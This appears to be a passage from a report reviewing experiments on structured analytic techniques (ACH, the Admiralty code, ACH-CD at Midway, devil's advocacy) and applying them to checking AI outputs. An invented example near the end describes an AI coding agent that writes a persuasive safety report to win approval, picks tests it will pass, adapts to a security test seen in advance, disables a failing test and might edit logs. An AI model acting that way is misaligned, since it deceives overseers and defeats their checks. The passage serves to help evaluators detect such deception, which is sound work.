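Legal decisions resemble an evaluator's work more closely, since a prosecutor's file also argues for one conclusion. Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*. Some learned about ACH, and the rest received general information about biases. All could then ask 6 questions from a list of 24, which included some likely to incriminate the suspect further and others likely to help clear them.

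Both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, rated exonerating evidence as more important than incriminating evidence, and thought guilt less likely after hearing the answers. ACH made no difference to how likely they thought guilt was, but there was little confirmation bias here for it to remove. Law students may already know to look for the other side of a case, or the general information about biases may have worked as well as ACH. Only about a third of the ACH group said they had used the matrix, and on average they rated its helpfulness at 57 out of 100. Organisations that hand out a worksheet for checking AI outputs should probably expect many people not to use it.

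### Whether the matrix helps by itself

One of the researchers behind the trial with fifty analysts has since led a test of the matrix without the rest of the ACH procedure. The team gave 161 staff and students at a British university problems with two hypotheses and twelve items of evidence, and told them which items were consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis. One group saw the standard ACH layout, with the hypotheses across the top. A second saw the same table with the hypotheses down the side. A third read a paragraph about each hypothesis.

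The team designed one problem so that people who counted only supporting evidence would choose hypothesis A, while those who counted contrary evidence, or weighed both kinds, would choose B. Most people with the sideways table chose B, while most of those with the standard layout or the paragraphs chose A. The researchers suggest that reading along a row is easier than reading down a column, and that dealing with one hypothesis at a time puts less strain on memory. If they are right, Heuer's instruction to work across the hypotheses one item at a time may have a drawback, although it also seems to be what makes people better at spotting useful evidence. The layout did not affect whether people noticed a change in the credibility of the evidence; about three quarters did in every group.

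The same team then tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets for confirmation bias, using the standard layout. About 66% weighed evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% relied only on supporting evidence, and 15% relied only on contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Those who weighed both were by far the most responsive to credibility. Forty of 41 changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, compared with three of the nine who used only contrary evidence. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that most of these analysts would do worse if they followed ACH's scoring rule.

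The researchers take this as evidence against the view that analysts are prone to confirmation bias. The tasks don't support so strong a conclusion, as the researchers partly concede, because participants had no theory of their own to protect and could not choose what to read. When Cheikes and colleagues let people form an opinion first, even the experienced analysts tended to favour it, with a correlation of 0.23 compared with 0.47 among the novices. An evaluator who has just read a persuasive answer is likewise starting with an opinion.

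### Grading doubtful sources

Intelligence reports often come with a letter and a number from the Admiralty code, a scheme NATO uses. The letter grades the source and the number grades the information.

| Letter | Can the source be relied on? | Number | Is the information believable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely | 1 | Completely |
| B | Usually | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly well | 3 | Possibly true |
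| D | Not usually | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | No | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

An informant with a long record of accuracy who passes on an unlikely story might get A5. F and 6 mean that nobody has enough information to give a grade, as with a walk-in informant the service has never dealt with before. They can be mistaken for the worst grades because they are listed last.

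Karvetski and Mandel used the Admiralty code to make a test of ACH more realistic. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them to judge whether each of six graffiti suspects was a gang member or a street artist. Participants received a background check on each suspect, which described one answer as "likely" or "highly likely", and statements from two informants with Admiralty grades. One group used ACH in a form copied from the Palo Alto software, while the other used no set technique.

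Before seeing any cases, the participants said what probability they attached to each phrase and grade. On average they gave 83% to a claim graded A1, 59% to one graded C3 and 44% to one graded F3. The last figure is strange because, when there are only two possible answers, a claim from an informant who is right 44% of the time is weak evidence for the opposite answer. Many participants had apparently read "cannot be judged" as "probably wrong".

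The cases had no correct answers, so the researchers compared each person's judgements with the result of applying Bayes' rule to that person's own numbers. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75%, F3 to mean 55% and A1 to mean 95%. According to the background check, the suspect is likely to be a street artist, so the odds are 3 to 1. An F3 informant agrees, which multiplies the odds by 0.55 ÷ 0.45, to about 3.7 to 1. Then an A1 informant says the suspect is in a gang. This divides the odds by 19, which outweighs the background check and the F3 report combined and lowers the probability that the suspect is a street artist to 16%.

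Participants were a long way from this standard, with or without ACH. Their judgements favoured the same answer as their own numbers only 65% of the time. The two probabilities they gave for a suspect added up to between 113% and 121% on average, depending on the case. They were also too cautious. After the researchers corrected the totals, the average judgement was 13 percentage points from an even chance, while the participants' own numbers implied 33. ACH improved none of this, and it may even have made people less consistent. Each case had a mirror image with the two answers swapped, and judgements of matching cases differed by 22 points among ACH users, compared with 18 in the other group. The gap between the groups was small and on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

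The matrices gave too much weight to uninformative reports. If a participant thinks that a certain grade of source is right half the time, reports with that grade should have no effect, but such reports had about 32% as much effect on the matrix as reports that participants considered certain. Karvetski and Mandel point out that three useless F3 informants might then cancel out one excellent A1 informant. The researchers could not check whether the other group made the same mistake, because that group filled in no matrix. The scoring is probably partly responsible, because it only halves the penalty for an item when its credibility drops from high to low.

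These measures are of coherence, meaning whether a person's judgements fit together, and coherent judgements can still be wrong. The ACH group also had much less training than the British analysts, with only one introductory slide and then instructions at each step. Even so, grading sources was supposed to be one of ACH's strengths.

An evaluator could apply the Admiralty code to an AI system. The letter, which rates the source's reliability, would come from the system's record on the same kind of question, and would have to be F (cannot be judged) for a new system or an unfamiliar subject. The number, which rates the claim's credibility, would come from comparing the claim with evidence from other sources. Rating the two separately might stop a system's good record in one field from making an odd claim in another seem more credible, but nobody in these experiments tried it.

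### Counting the same evidence twice

In the experiment that compared ACH with a stepwise version of Bayes' rule, Karvetski and colleagues included two perfectly correlated cues. The second cue added no information to the first, just as a second newspaper adds nothing if it prints the same agency report. ACH users tended to rate the two cues as though they were independent evidence, and making the redundancy more obvious strengthened this tendency. Karvetski and Mandel suspect that ACH encourages people to copy a repeating pattern down the matrix. If two rows look alike, it feels consistent to give them the same marks, and the total then counts the same evidence twice.

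This error could be serious with AI outputs. Suppose a chatbot gives ten reasons to believe that a company is about to fail, each of which would deserve a likelihood ratio of 1.5 on its own. If the reasons were independent, together they would multiply the odds by about 58 (1.5^10) and raise a probability of 50% to 98%. But if all ten derive from one analyst's forecast, they are a single piece of evidence, and the evaluator should raise the probability only to 60%. An ACH user who marks each reason as inconsistent with the company's survival would score that hypothesis −10 instead of −1.

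The reasons in a chatbot's answer all come from the chatbot, which may have relied on the same mistaken source for all of them or been instructed to argue for one side. Longer answers make this worse, and AI persuaders make far more claims per conversation than humans do. The obvious remedy is to group the points by source before rating them and give each group one row. A reminder to watch for repetition may not be enough, given what happened when Karvetski and colleagues made the repetition easier to see. Points become more independent when the evaluator checks them against separate records, so confirming three of the ten in the company's accounts, its court filings and its suppliers' statements would be more useful than reading another ten.

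### The case for the techniques, and what critics reply

Heuer's 1999 chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, calls the method "a surprisingly effective, proven process". Five years later, Cheikes and colleagues wrote that no experiment had yet directly tested whether ACH reduced confirmation bias, so "proven" cannot have meant proven by experiment. Heuer later took a more modest position, which Karvetski and Mandel summarise as the view that structured techniques are imperfect but almost certainly do no harm and probably do some good. He conceded more to the critics in the manual he wrote with Randolph Pherson. In the passages reproduced in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), they describe the manual as a guide to testing the techniques as well as using them, with procedures for evaluating and validating them.

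Accuracy was never the only argument for ACH. Heuer recommended it especially for controversial questions, where analysts want to leave an audit trail of what they considered and how they reached their judgement. Gustafson's *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* has recently restated this case for commanders who have to act on intelligence. Gustafson argues that a commander cannot judge whether an unstructured assessment is sound, even if it makes a good story, because it does not set out the evidence, assumptions and rejected alternatives as a structured one does. In Gustafson's view, critics who object that the techniques do not reliably improve accuracy have misunderstood their purpose. Gustafson describes them as "thinking tools" and argues that even a modest gain in discipline makes a catastrophic mistake less likely. They also leave a record that analysts can learn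 from once events have shown who was right.

Managers who must sign off a recommendation want to see the reasoning as well as the answer, and so do people who approve the output of an AI system. But an audit trail is useful only if it records the reasoning that produced the conclusion, and in the trial with fifty analysts some of the matrices did not do so.

The claim about catastrophic mistakes is also a claim about accuracy, so the experiments bear on it. Gustafson suggests that structured analysis may explain why American and British analysts foresaw the full-scale Russian invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when France and Germany did not, and that a lack of it may explain the failure to foresee the fall of Kabul in 2021. Gustafson is right to be tentative, because the countries' services probably differed in what they had collected as well as in how they analysed it, and structured techniques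 had been official policy for American analysts for well over a decade when Kabul fell.

To learn from the record, Gustafson has in mind measures such as the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasters' probabilities and what happened. Such measures require analysts to write down probabilities, but standard ACH yields only a ranking, and Karvetski and Mandel criticise it for not making the hypotheses' probabilities explicit. A dated list of forecasts, with a sentence or two of reasons, would serve this purpose better than a matrix. Gustafson also reports, from 2025 research on British intelligence products, that combining structured reasoning with standard language about uncertainty makes intelligence more reliable and easier to act on, but gives no figures and doesn't explain how the research measured this.

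Stephen Coulthart's 2017 review of twelve core techniques recommends using them and is the main academic assessment in their favour. Coulthart's earlier study, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, starts from the poor record of unaided experts, citing research by Philip Tetlock in which even the best analysts were accurate less than 35% of the time. It calls its own evaluation of the twelve techniques a modest attempt. Poor unaided judgement is a reason to look for help, but it doesn't show that any particular technique works. The 2017 review predates the trial with fifty analysts and most of the experiments described here.

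A later review of ACH alone found seven articles describing six experiments. The two reviewers concluded that the method as a whole has little or no benefit for the quality of judgement and may do harm, though parts of it might help. They advised intelligence organisations to stop making analysts learn or use it. One of the reviewers had helped to run several of the experiments, but Whitesmith, Maegherman and colleagues, and Cheikes and colleagues worked separately from that reviewer's group, and none of them found a reliable benefit either.

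Defenders of ACH can object that these experiments don't resemble real analysis. Participants in the best-known trials had exact percentages, perfectly accurate information and a fixed list of hypotheses, whereas real analysts deal with rumours, talk to colleagues and have weeks to change their minds. Karvetski and Mandel accept that exact numbers made the earlier tasks artificial, so they switched to vague words and graded informants, but ACH still did not help. The USS Iowa task used 60 items of evidence from a real case, including experts who contradicted one another. *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter in a book by Whitesmith, compares studies from inside and outside intelligence and finds no compelling evidence that order effects or confirmation bias work differently in intelligence.

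These replies leave open whether ACH helps people think of explanations that would not otherwise have occurred to them. The Iowa and graffiti experiments could not show this because the researchers supplied the hypotheses, as in the trial with fifty analysts.

If laboratory tests are no evidence about real analysis, as defenders of ACH object, then their own case for ACH has to rest on studies of real analysis, and there are very few. Artner and colleagues proposed several ways to do such studies, but according to Artner the intelligence community did not pay to continue their small pilot.

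Critics add that a technique takes time to learn and apply, and Karvetski and Mandel argue that it can shift attention from the problem to the procedure. They suggest that ACH may therefore hinder the best analysts most and perhaps help the weakest, which would fit the contrast between novices and experienced analysts in the Iowa experiment. Nobody has yet tested this properly. For organisations that ask non-specialists to check AI outputs, such a test may be the most useful ACH experiment still to be done.

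Other ways of structuring a problem have shown more promise. Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts a short lesson in sorting imagined cases into a tree of whole numbers. For example, if 40 detainees out of 100 are hostile and 30 of those speak a certain language, while 15 of the 60 friendly ones also speak it, then 30 of the 45 speakers are hostile. The share of analysts who consistently chose the answer they had rated more probable rose from 53% before the lesson to 83% after it, and the analysts' probabilities also came closer to Bayes' rule. Mandel tested them immediately after the lesson, so the improvement may not have lasted. The stepwise version of Bayes' rule that Karvetski and colleagues tried did not make people more accurate, so using a sound formula does not guarantee better judgments. Still,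 the tree has a separate place for base rates, which the ACH matrix lacks.

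## Adding deception as a hypothesis: the battle of Midway reanalysed

ACH leaves out more than base rates. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004), two researchers at the American research company MITRE, argue that ordinary ACH can make an analyst easier to deceive because it does not prompt the analyst to ask how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. They argue that this probability matters most when somebody may be lying. They propose a modified version, ACH-CD (for counter-deception), and try it out on the intelligence that the Japanese navy had before the battle of Midway in June 1942.

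### The krypton example

Suppose sensors detect krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. Stech and Elsässer describe krypton as a by-product of uranium enrichment, so an analyst may conclude that the country is probably enriching uranium for a weapons programme. (The krypton that indicates nuclear work actually comes from reprocessing used reactor fuel, but this doesn't affect the logic.) Engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks, so in a country with many pipelines, sensors may well detect it whether or not anyone is enriching uranium.

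Stech and Elsässer give no figures, so these are illustrative. Suppose 10% of such countries are enriching uranium, and sensors would detect krypton in 90% of those and 5% of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.05 = 18, so a detection raises the odds of enrichment from 1:9 to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If sensors would detect krypton in 50% of the others, the likelihood ratio is only 1.8 and the probability is 17%. An analyst is likely to think first of the 90% figure, which is the same in both cases.

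A deceiver can exploit this. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a country might release krypton on purpose, as a cheap way to frighten its neighbours. Suppose pipeline testing is rare, as in the first case, but 5% of countries without a programme would bluff like this, and sensors would detect the gas in 90% of those cases. The false positive rate then rises from 5% to about 9%, and the probability of enrichment falls from 67% to 52%.

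The criticism of ACH is only partly fair. Pope and Jøsang (2005), in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses using Subjective Logic*, agree that analysts who ignore false positives are easier to deceive, but think that Stech and Elsässer may have read the method more narrowly than Heuer intended. An analyst who follows Heuer and works across each row compares the krypton with every hypothesis. If "pipeline testing" and "bluff" each have a column, the analyst can see that the gas fits them as well as it fits enrichment. If the only columns are "enriching" and "not enriching", the analyst can easily mark the gas as inconsistent with the second and move on. Much of the protection therefore comes from having the right hypotheses in the matrix.

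Two other features of ACH look risky when someone is trying to mislead the analyst. *Formal Methods of Countering Deception and Misperception in Intelligence Analysis*, by Pope, Jøsang and McAnally, objects to deleting evidence that only weakly separates the hypotheses. A deceiver will concentrate on faking or hiding the strong indicators and may neglect the minor ones. Three independent minor items with a likelihood ratio of 2 each can cancel out one planted item with a ratio of 8, but not if the analyst has already deleted them. The paper also rejects the rule of preferring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. When sources are untrustworthy, the true hypothesis may have the most evidence against it, and a competent deceiver will try to bring this about.

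### Why deception usually works

More than twenty years earlier, Heuer (1981) had concluded in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that it is far easier to reinforce what a target already believes than to change the target's mind. The best evidence came from the historian Barton Whaley, who had studied 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases in which someone attempted it, and 79% of the cases exploited the target's preconceptions. The success rate may be too high, since failed deceptions probably attract less attention from historians. But in every case the victim had some warning, so a lack of information cannot explain the victims' failures.

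People explain warnings away. During the Second World War, British intelligence tried to discredit one of the German agents it had turned, to make its other turned agents look more trustworthy. The Germans kept trusting the agent, however blatantly the agent behaved. Beliefs can also outlast the evidence for them. In an experiment that Heuer describes, people tried to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and received feedback unrelated to their performance. They continued to believe the feedback even after the researchers told them this. An evaluator who learns that an AI invented its explanation may likewise continue to believe the conclusion.

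Greater suspicion does not solve the problem. Whaley found ten cases in which an enemy had obtained detailed attack plans, five genuine and five fabricated. The recipients believed all five fabricated plans but only one of the genuine ones, so their discernment was −80 percentage points (20% of genuine plans accepted minus 100% of fakes). A 1973 report from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described such judgements as significantly worse than coin tossing, according to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *DARPA Document* (2016). Ten cases are few, but they show that people can doubt genuine information and still believe fabrications.

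Heuer's plausible explanation is that analysts who are alert to deception trust all their evidence less and so rely more on their preconceptions, which the deceiver is usually exploiting. They tend to dismiss as fake the evidence that does not fit those preconceptions. Once they suspect a plot, they can interpret almost anything as part of it, as the CIA did with the defector Nosenko. In November 1977, Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announcement of a visit to Jerusalem was most likely cover for an Egyptian attack, but Sadat came and addressed the Israeli parliament.

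Heuer recommended testing several hypotheses systematically, some with deception and some without.

### What ACH-CD adds

ACH-CD turns this advice into a procedure. For strategic questions, such as whether Iran has a nuclear weapons programme, the analyst lists mutually exclusive hypotheses, including any that involve deception, and the software adds one labelled "Other". For each item of evidence and each hypothesis, the analyst then estimates how likely the item would be if the hypothesis were true and how likely if it were false. The software enters these estimates in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked hypotheses, events and reports, and can update the network by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in.

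The software can also calculate a likelihood ratio for observations that nobody has made yet. A version for tactical situations sorts these into three groups: those that an enemy with a given plan would have to hide, those that reveal nothing either way, and those that an enemy might fake to suggest a different plan. Analysts can then ask for more intelligence on the first group. The absence of an expected observation is often the most informative evidence. *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) found that Bayesian networks performed better when they included such negative evidence, although this result concerns the models, not how well people use them.

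The method is laborious, since four hypotheses and eighteen items of evidence require 144 estimates. Each item needs two probabilities per hypothesis, one if the hypothesis is true and one if it is false. The second is redundant in principle, because it can be calculated from the item's probability under the other hypotheses and how likely each of those is. Asking for both may catch mistakes, but it also gives people more chances to contradict themselves, as participants in the ACH experiments often did.

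Stech and Elsässer also distinguish between local and global deception. Local deception, in their broad use of the term, is a problem with one source, such as a broken sensor or an agent who invents a story to earn more money. Global deception is a coordinated effort by the adversary. A single report may look the same in either case. A blank photograph may be due to fog or a smokescreen, and a false report may come from a greedy agent or a double agent. An analyst can tell them apart only by comparing many reports, because unrelated faults are unlikely to all support the same story.

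This is a good reason to look for evidence from independent channels. R. V. Jones, who was in charge of British scientific intelligence during the Second World War, gave a talk at the CIA in 1993 called *Some Lessons in Intelligence*. In it he compares an intelligence service to a head that relies on sight, hearing, smell and touch. The opponent tries to block some of these channels and send consistent false signals through the others. Jones recommends adding more channels, so that the opponent has more to fake, and examining each one in more detail, so that a fake has to be more sophisticated. For example, faked readings may have a normal average but vary less than genuine ones would.

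Stech and Elsässer combine Jones's ideas with work by Whaley and a co-author on incongruities, which are mismatches between what analysts observe and what a genuine event would produce. One incongruity proves little, since real events are full of oddities, but it becomes useful when it helps analysts decide which channel to check next.

### What the Japanese navy could have known

Japan planned to invade Midway, a small American island in the Pacific, and destroy the rest of the US Pacific Fleet. The plan relied on the Americans being surprised and sending their carriers to retake the island. Japanese planners had also considered that the Americans might be surprised but stay away, or might already be waiting in ambush.

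In fact, American codebreakers had helped reconstruct more than 90% of the plan. The Pacific Fleet broadcast misleading radio traffic to make its carriers seem far away in the southwest Pacific while they moved into position near Midway. They sank all four carriers in the Japanese strike force.

The Japanese had some clues. Their aircraft had seen two American carriers near the Solomon Islands in mid-May, and radio intercepts continued to place them in the South Pacific until 3 June. But nobody had sighted them there after 17 May, and they had no obvious reason to stay. American forces shot down every long-range reconnaissance flight to Midway. American patrols from the island extended their range from 500 to 700 miles, and urgent radio traffic around Hawaii increased sharply.

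Stech and Elsässer first count the items for and against each response. Ordinary ACH gives nine items for and nine against the response that Japan expected, and ten for and seven against the ambush. ACH-CD gives eight for and nine against the expected response, and nine for and seven against the ambush. The results are similar, and neither method clearly favours any response. This alone should have worried planners who were risking their best carriers on one response.

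The counts have two flaws. One of the eighteen items is a scout's report of American carriers at 8:20 a.m. on 4 June, when the battle had already begun. Without it, nine items support an ambush and seven count against it under ACH, while eight support it and seven count against it under ACH-CD. Several other items are the Japanese navy's own opinions. For example, the strike force's belief on 3 June that no carriers were nearby counts as evidence against an ambush, although that belief was what needed testing.

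The Bayesian network gives a much more dramatic result. Stech and Elsässer start with a 70% probability for the response Japan expected and 9% for an ambush, then add the evidence in chronological order.

| American response | Before the evidence | April 1942 | May 1942 | 3 June 1942 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprised, sends carriers to retake Midway | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| Surprised, does not respond | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
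| Waiting in ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

Raising the probability of an ambush from 9% to 98% requires the combined evidence to be about 500 times as probable with an ambush as without one. Seventeen independent items (the list without the scout's report) could achieve this with an average likelihood ratio of only 1.44. An average of 1.2 would give a final probability of 69%, and 1.1 would give 33%. Few people could confidently say whether a lost reconnaissance flight deserves a ratio of 1.1 or 1.4, yet differences this small determine whether the network predicts an ambush. Treating related items as independent would also exaggerate the result, and many of these clues had the same cause, the strengthening of Midway's defences.

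The reanalysis is a demonstration in hindsight, not an experiment. Stech and Elsässer chose the evidence, the starting probabilities and the likelihoods, and they knew how the battle had ended. They also had a lot of freedom in deciding what counts as a sign of deception. Their list of tactics includes hiding things, displaying them ostentatiously, and hinting at the truth so suspiciously that the target rejects it. With a list this broad, an analyst could find signs of deception in almost any set of reports. A fair test would give analysts cases with and without deception, withhold the outcomes, and count false alarms as well as successes.

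A better matrix probably would not have saved the Japanese carriers either. The navy's war games in early May raised the possibility that American carriers would appear on the strike force's flank, but the umpire prevented the players from planning a proper response. On 2 June, the Naval Staff concluded that the Americans had discovered the operation and might be planning an ambush, but its message never reached the strike force. The Japanese thought of the right hypothesis without ACH-CD, and the method does not address an overbearing umpire or a failed transmission.

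Perhaps the most useful idea in the reconstruction is an experiment Japan could have tried. Stech and Elsässer suggest that a realistic feint towards New Guinea or Australia in late May might have shown that the American carriers were no longer in the area. The Americans had done something similar. They suspected that "AF" in Japanese messages meant Midway, so they had the island report over open radio that it was short of water. Japanese intelligence then reported that "AF" was short of water. The Americans could trust this result because the Japanese did not know they were being tested.

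### Checklists and the lack of tests

Few organisations will build a Bayesian network for every doubtful report, and the usual alternative is a checklist. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* describes one by Randolph Pherson, Heuer's co-author, that has four parts, each with its own acronym:

- **MOM:** motive, opportunity and means
- **POP:** past opposition practices
- **MOSES:** manipulability of sources
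- **EVE:** evaluation of evidence

The first two mostly help an analyst to set the base rate of deception before reading a report. The other two concern how easily someone could have faked the evidence and whether it agrees with other evidence, so they bear on the likelihood ratio. Analysts need both, but they can easily mistake a motive for proof of deception. A seller, for example, has the same motive to praise a car whether it is good or bad. According to *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*, Heuer and Pherson's manual also includes a "structured self-critique", in which a team considers the potential for deception when it reviews its own conclusions. By then, the team may be too attached to those conclusions to consider deception seriously.

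If most deceptions exploit what the target already believes, as Whaley found, then information that fits analysts' assumptions perfectly needs at least as much checking as information that challenges them. MacDonald instead recommends caution about information that would force analysts to change their key assumptions or shift resources. It is reasonable to ask for strong evidence before a major change, but this advice seems to direct suspicion at the wrong information.

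There seems to be no published controlled test of ACH-CD or these checklists, a gap typical of the field. At a US National Academies workshop, Neil Thomason reported finding only six papers on ACH, compared with many hundreds on eyewitness identification from the same period. A CIA-published history of counter-deception work describes 35 years with few relevant studies and little demonstrable expertise.

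The closest experimental research is on catching liars in interviews. Masip et al. (2017), in *Learning to Detect Deception*, note that even the most reliable behavioural cues are only weakly related to truth or deception, which limits what training in them can achieve. *A short guide to aid in deception detection*, from the British security research centre CREST, describes a method in which interviewers encourage people to give as many verifiable details as possible, then use how many they give to help judge whether the account is true. This relies on liars being reluctant to give checkable details. It probably wouldn't work with an AI, which can produce any number of plausible details, so evaluators would have to check the details and not just count them.

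### An AI report that software is safe

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. An AI coding agent has changed a company's payment software and reports that the change is safe to release. The report is two pages long. It lists the attacks that the agent considered and explains clearly why each would fail. The evaluator considers three hypotheses:

- **Correct:** the software is safe.
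- **Honestly mistaken:** the software has a flaw that the agent missed.
- **Written to win approval:** the software has a flaw, and the agent wrote whatever was most likely to get the change accepted.

An agent might also seek approval for software that happens to be safe. That case counts as "correct" here, so that no two hypotheses can both be true. Based on the agent's record, the evaluator gives the hypotheses probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. The evaluator then estimates how likely each observation would be under each hypothesis.

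| Observation | Correct | Honestly mistaken | Written to win approval | Likelihood ratio for "correct" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report gives a fluent justification | 95% | 95% | 99% | 0.99 |
| The software passes tests that the agent wrote | 98% | 80% | 95% | 1.17 |
| The software passes an independent security test | 95% | 20% | 20% | 4.75 |

The last column divides the probability under "correct" by the average of the other two, weighted by their base rates of 15% and 5%.

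The fluent justification is nearly worthless as evidence because the agent would have written one whether or not the software was safe. The probability that the software is safe therefore stays at 80%. A good explanation from a human engineer is some evidence that a design is sound, because an engineer might struggle to write two convincing pages in defence of a bad one, but a language model can do it in seconds. The claims in the report may still be useful, but only once somebody has checked them. For example, the evaluator can test the claim that the program rejects negative payments by trying to make one.

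The agent's own tests are slightly better evidence and raise the probability that the software is safe to 82%. An agent that overlooked a flaw when writing the software may well overlook it again when writing the tests, and an agent seeking approval can choose tests that the software will pass. Passing the independent test raises the probability to 95%, because flawed software usually fails it whatever the agent reports. If the software fails that test, the probability drops to 20%.

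The security test must be independent of the agent. If the agent had seen the test in advance and could adapt the software to pass it, flawed software from an approval-seeking agent might pass 90% of the time instead of 20%. A pass would still reduce the probability of an honest mistake from 15% to about 4%, but it would slightly raise the probability that the report was written to win approval, from 5% to 5.4%. An evaluator who looked only at the test's record of catching errors would not notice that it failed to catch deception.

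In ACH-CD, the evaluator also looks for what an approval-seeking agent would have to hide, such as a log entry showing that the agent switched off a failing test just before it wrote the report. Suppose such an entry accompanies 2% of correct reports, 3% of honestly mistaken ones and 40% of those written to win approval. Finding one would raise the probability of the third hypothesis from 5% to 49%. Finding none would lower it only to 3%, and even that assumes the agent cannot edit the log.

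The distinction between local and global deception becomes useful when the evaluator has many old reports. An agent that makes honest mistakes should sometimes flag safe software as well as pass flawed software. If all eight of an agent's mistakes favoured approval, chance would be a poor explanation, since the probability of this is 1 in 256 if mistakes are equally likely to go either way. They may not be, because overlooking a real flaw is easier than inventing one. But the pattern would still justify a closer look, which no single report could do.

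An ordinary ACH matrix with the same three columns would also show that the fluent justification fits every hypothesis. Much of the benefit therefore comes from listing "written to win approval" as a hypothesis, which requires no software and very little time. The probabilities are more useful for deciding which check to make next.

### When deception is rare

When very few reports are deceptive, even a good test for deception will mostly raise false alarms. If 10 out of 1,000 AI reports are deceptive, and a check flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 10% of the rest, it will flag 9 deceptive reports and 99 honest ones, so only one flag in twelve will be right. If 200 of the 1,000 were deceptive, about 69% of the same check's flags would be right. With only 10 deceptive reports, the check could flag no more than about 1% of honest reports for half its flags to be right.

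Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the evaluator does with the flagged reports. If examining a report costs £500, examining all 108 costs £54,000. Nine of them are deceptive, so the check pays for itself if accepting a deceptive report would do more than £6,000 of damage. That much damage is likely for payment software but unlikely for a meeting summary. An evaluator who rejects every flagged report without examining it saves the £54,000 but loses 99 honest reports.

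False alarms also wear people down. Heuer notes that an adversary can deliberately provoke several false warnings so that the target ignores the real one. Whitesmith's experiment suggests that few people may need a reminder to be suspicious. They may have more need for a quick way to check whether their suspicion is justified.

In December 1943, the American chiefs of staff reasonably suspected that the evidence for the V-1, a German flying bomb, might be a trick to divert effort from the Normandy landings. Britain had asked them for equipment to defend against it. They offered to help if an expert of their choice could see all the evidence, rather than rejecting it. They sent H. P. Robertson, a mathematician from Princeton. Jones, who resented the inspection, recalls that Robertson was convinced within an hour. The first V-1s fell on London in June 1944.

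## Devil's advocates and other assigned critics in human groups

ACH and ACH-CD leave analysts to question their own reasoning, but that job can also be given to someone else. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, traces the devil's advocate to Pope Sixtus V, who created the position in the late sixteenth century to help vet candidates for sainthood. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, the American intelligence services made a little-known attempt to set up a devil's advocacy programme. Most of the experiments on devil's advocacy, however, come from management researchers and social psychologists.

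### Four ways to organise disagreement

Suppose a company plans to build a factory abroad because it expects wages there to stay low. It could test the plan in any of these ways:

| Method | What people do | In the factory example |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | A critic attacks the plan and its assumptions | The critic asks what happens if wages rise |
| Dialectical inquiry | A second team starts from opposed assumptions, builds an opposed plan and debates it with the first | The second team assumes that wages will rise and proposes automating the factory at home |
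| Rival team | A second team works from the same evidence and reaches its own conclusion | The second team studies the same wage figures and may recommend the foreign factory too |
| Premortem | Everyone assumes that the plan has failed and explains why | It is two years later and the factory has closed |

In devil's advocacy, a plan's supporters usually write down the plan and its assumptions, hear objections, and then answer them or revise the plan, over several rounds if necessary. Unlike dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy doesn't require a better alternative, a difference Cosier called fundamental. Cosier thought criticism alone might bring the same benefits, which would save groups the considerable work of preparing a second plan.

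### Conflict compared with consensus

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan published the best-known comparison in 1986. They asked 120 MBA students, in groups of four, to recommend a strategy for a company described in a business case. In the conflict groups, one pair wrote a recommendation and listed its assumptions, and the other pair either criticised these (devil's advocacy) or drew up a counter-plan (dialectical inquiry). The consensus groups talked until everyone agreed. Judges rated the recommendations and assumptions of both kinds of conflict group higher than those of the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were keener to work together again.

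Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, followed fast-advancing middle managers over time, and both conflict methods again did better than consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, reported that conflict groups produced better work than their average member, while consensus groups did not. This suggests that the conflict methods make better use of members' abilities. Beating the average member is a fairly weak test, though, since a group could do it just by recognising its best member and adopting that person's answer.

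Researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups. Contrary to the 1986 result, devil's advocacy produced better assumptions, although the groups using it took longer. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), students and experienced managers ran companies in a business game. Dialectical inquiry left the companies better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants found it more satisfying.

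Most of these results are ratings of quality, not measures of accuracy. The companies in the cases never carried out the plans, so nobody knows which would have worked. The judges may also have rewarded groups for setting out their assumptions clearly, which the conflict methods require. A business game is a somewhat better test because the simulated market responds to the players' decisions.

Some older experiments used tasks with right answers. Schwenk and Cosier (1980), in *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods*, measured how well people made predictions. Many studies of this type had participants learn to predict an outcome from several cues, as a manager might predict sales from price and advertising. But Schweiger and Finger (1984), in *The comparative effectiveness of dialectical inquiry and Devil's advocacy*, found signs that the order in which participants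 received the material affected the results, so the task may partly explain the apparent differences between methods.

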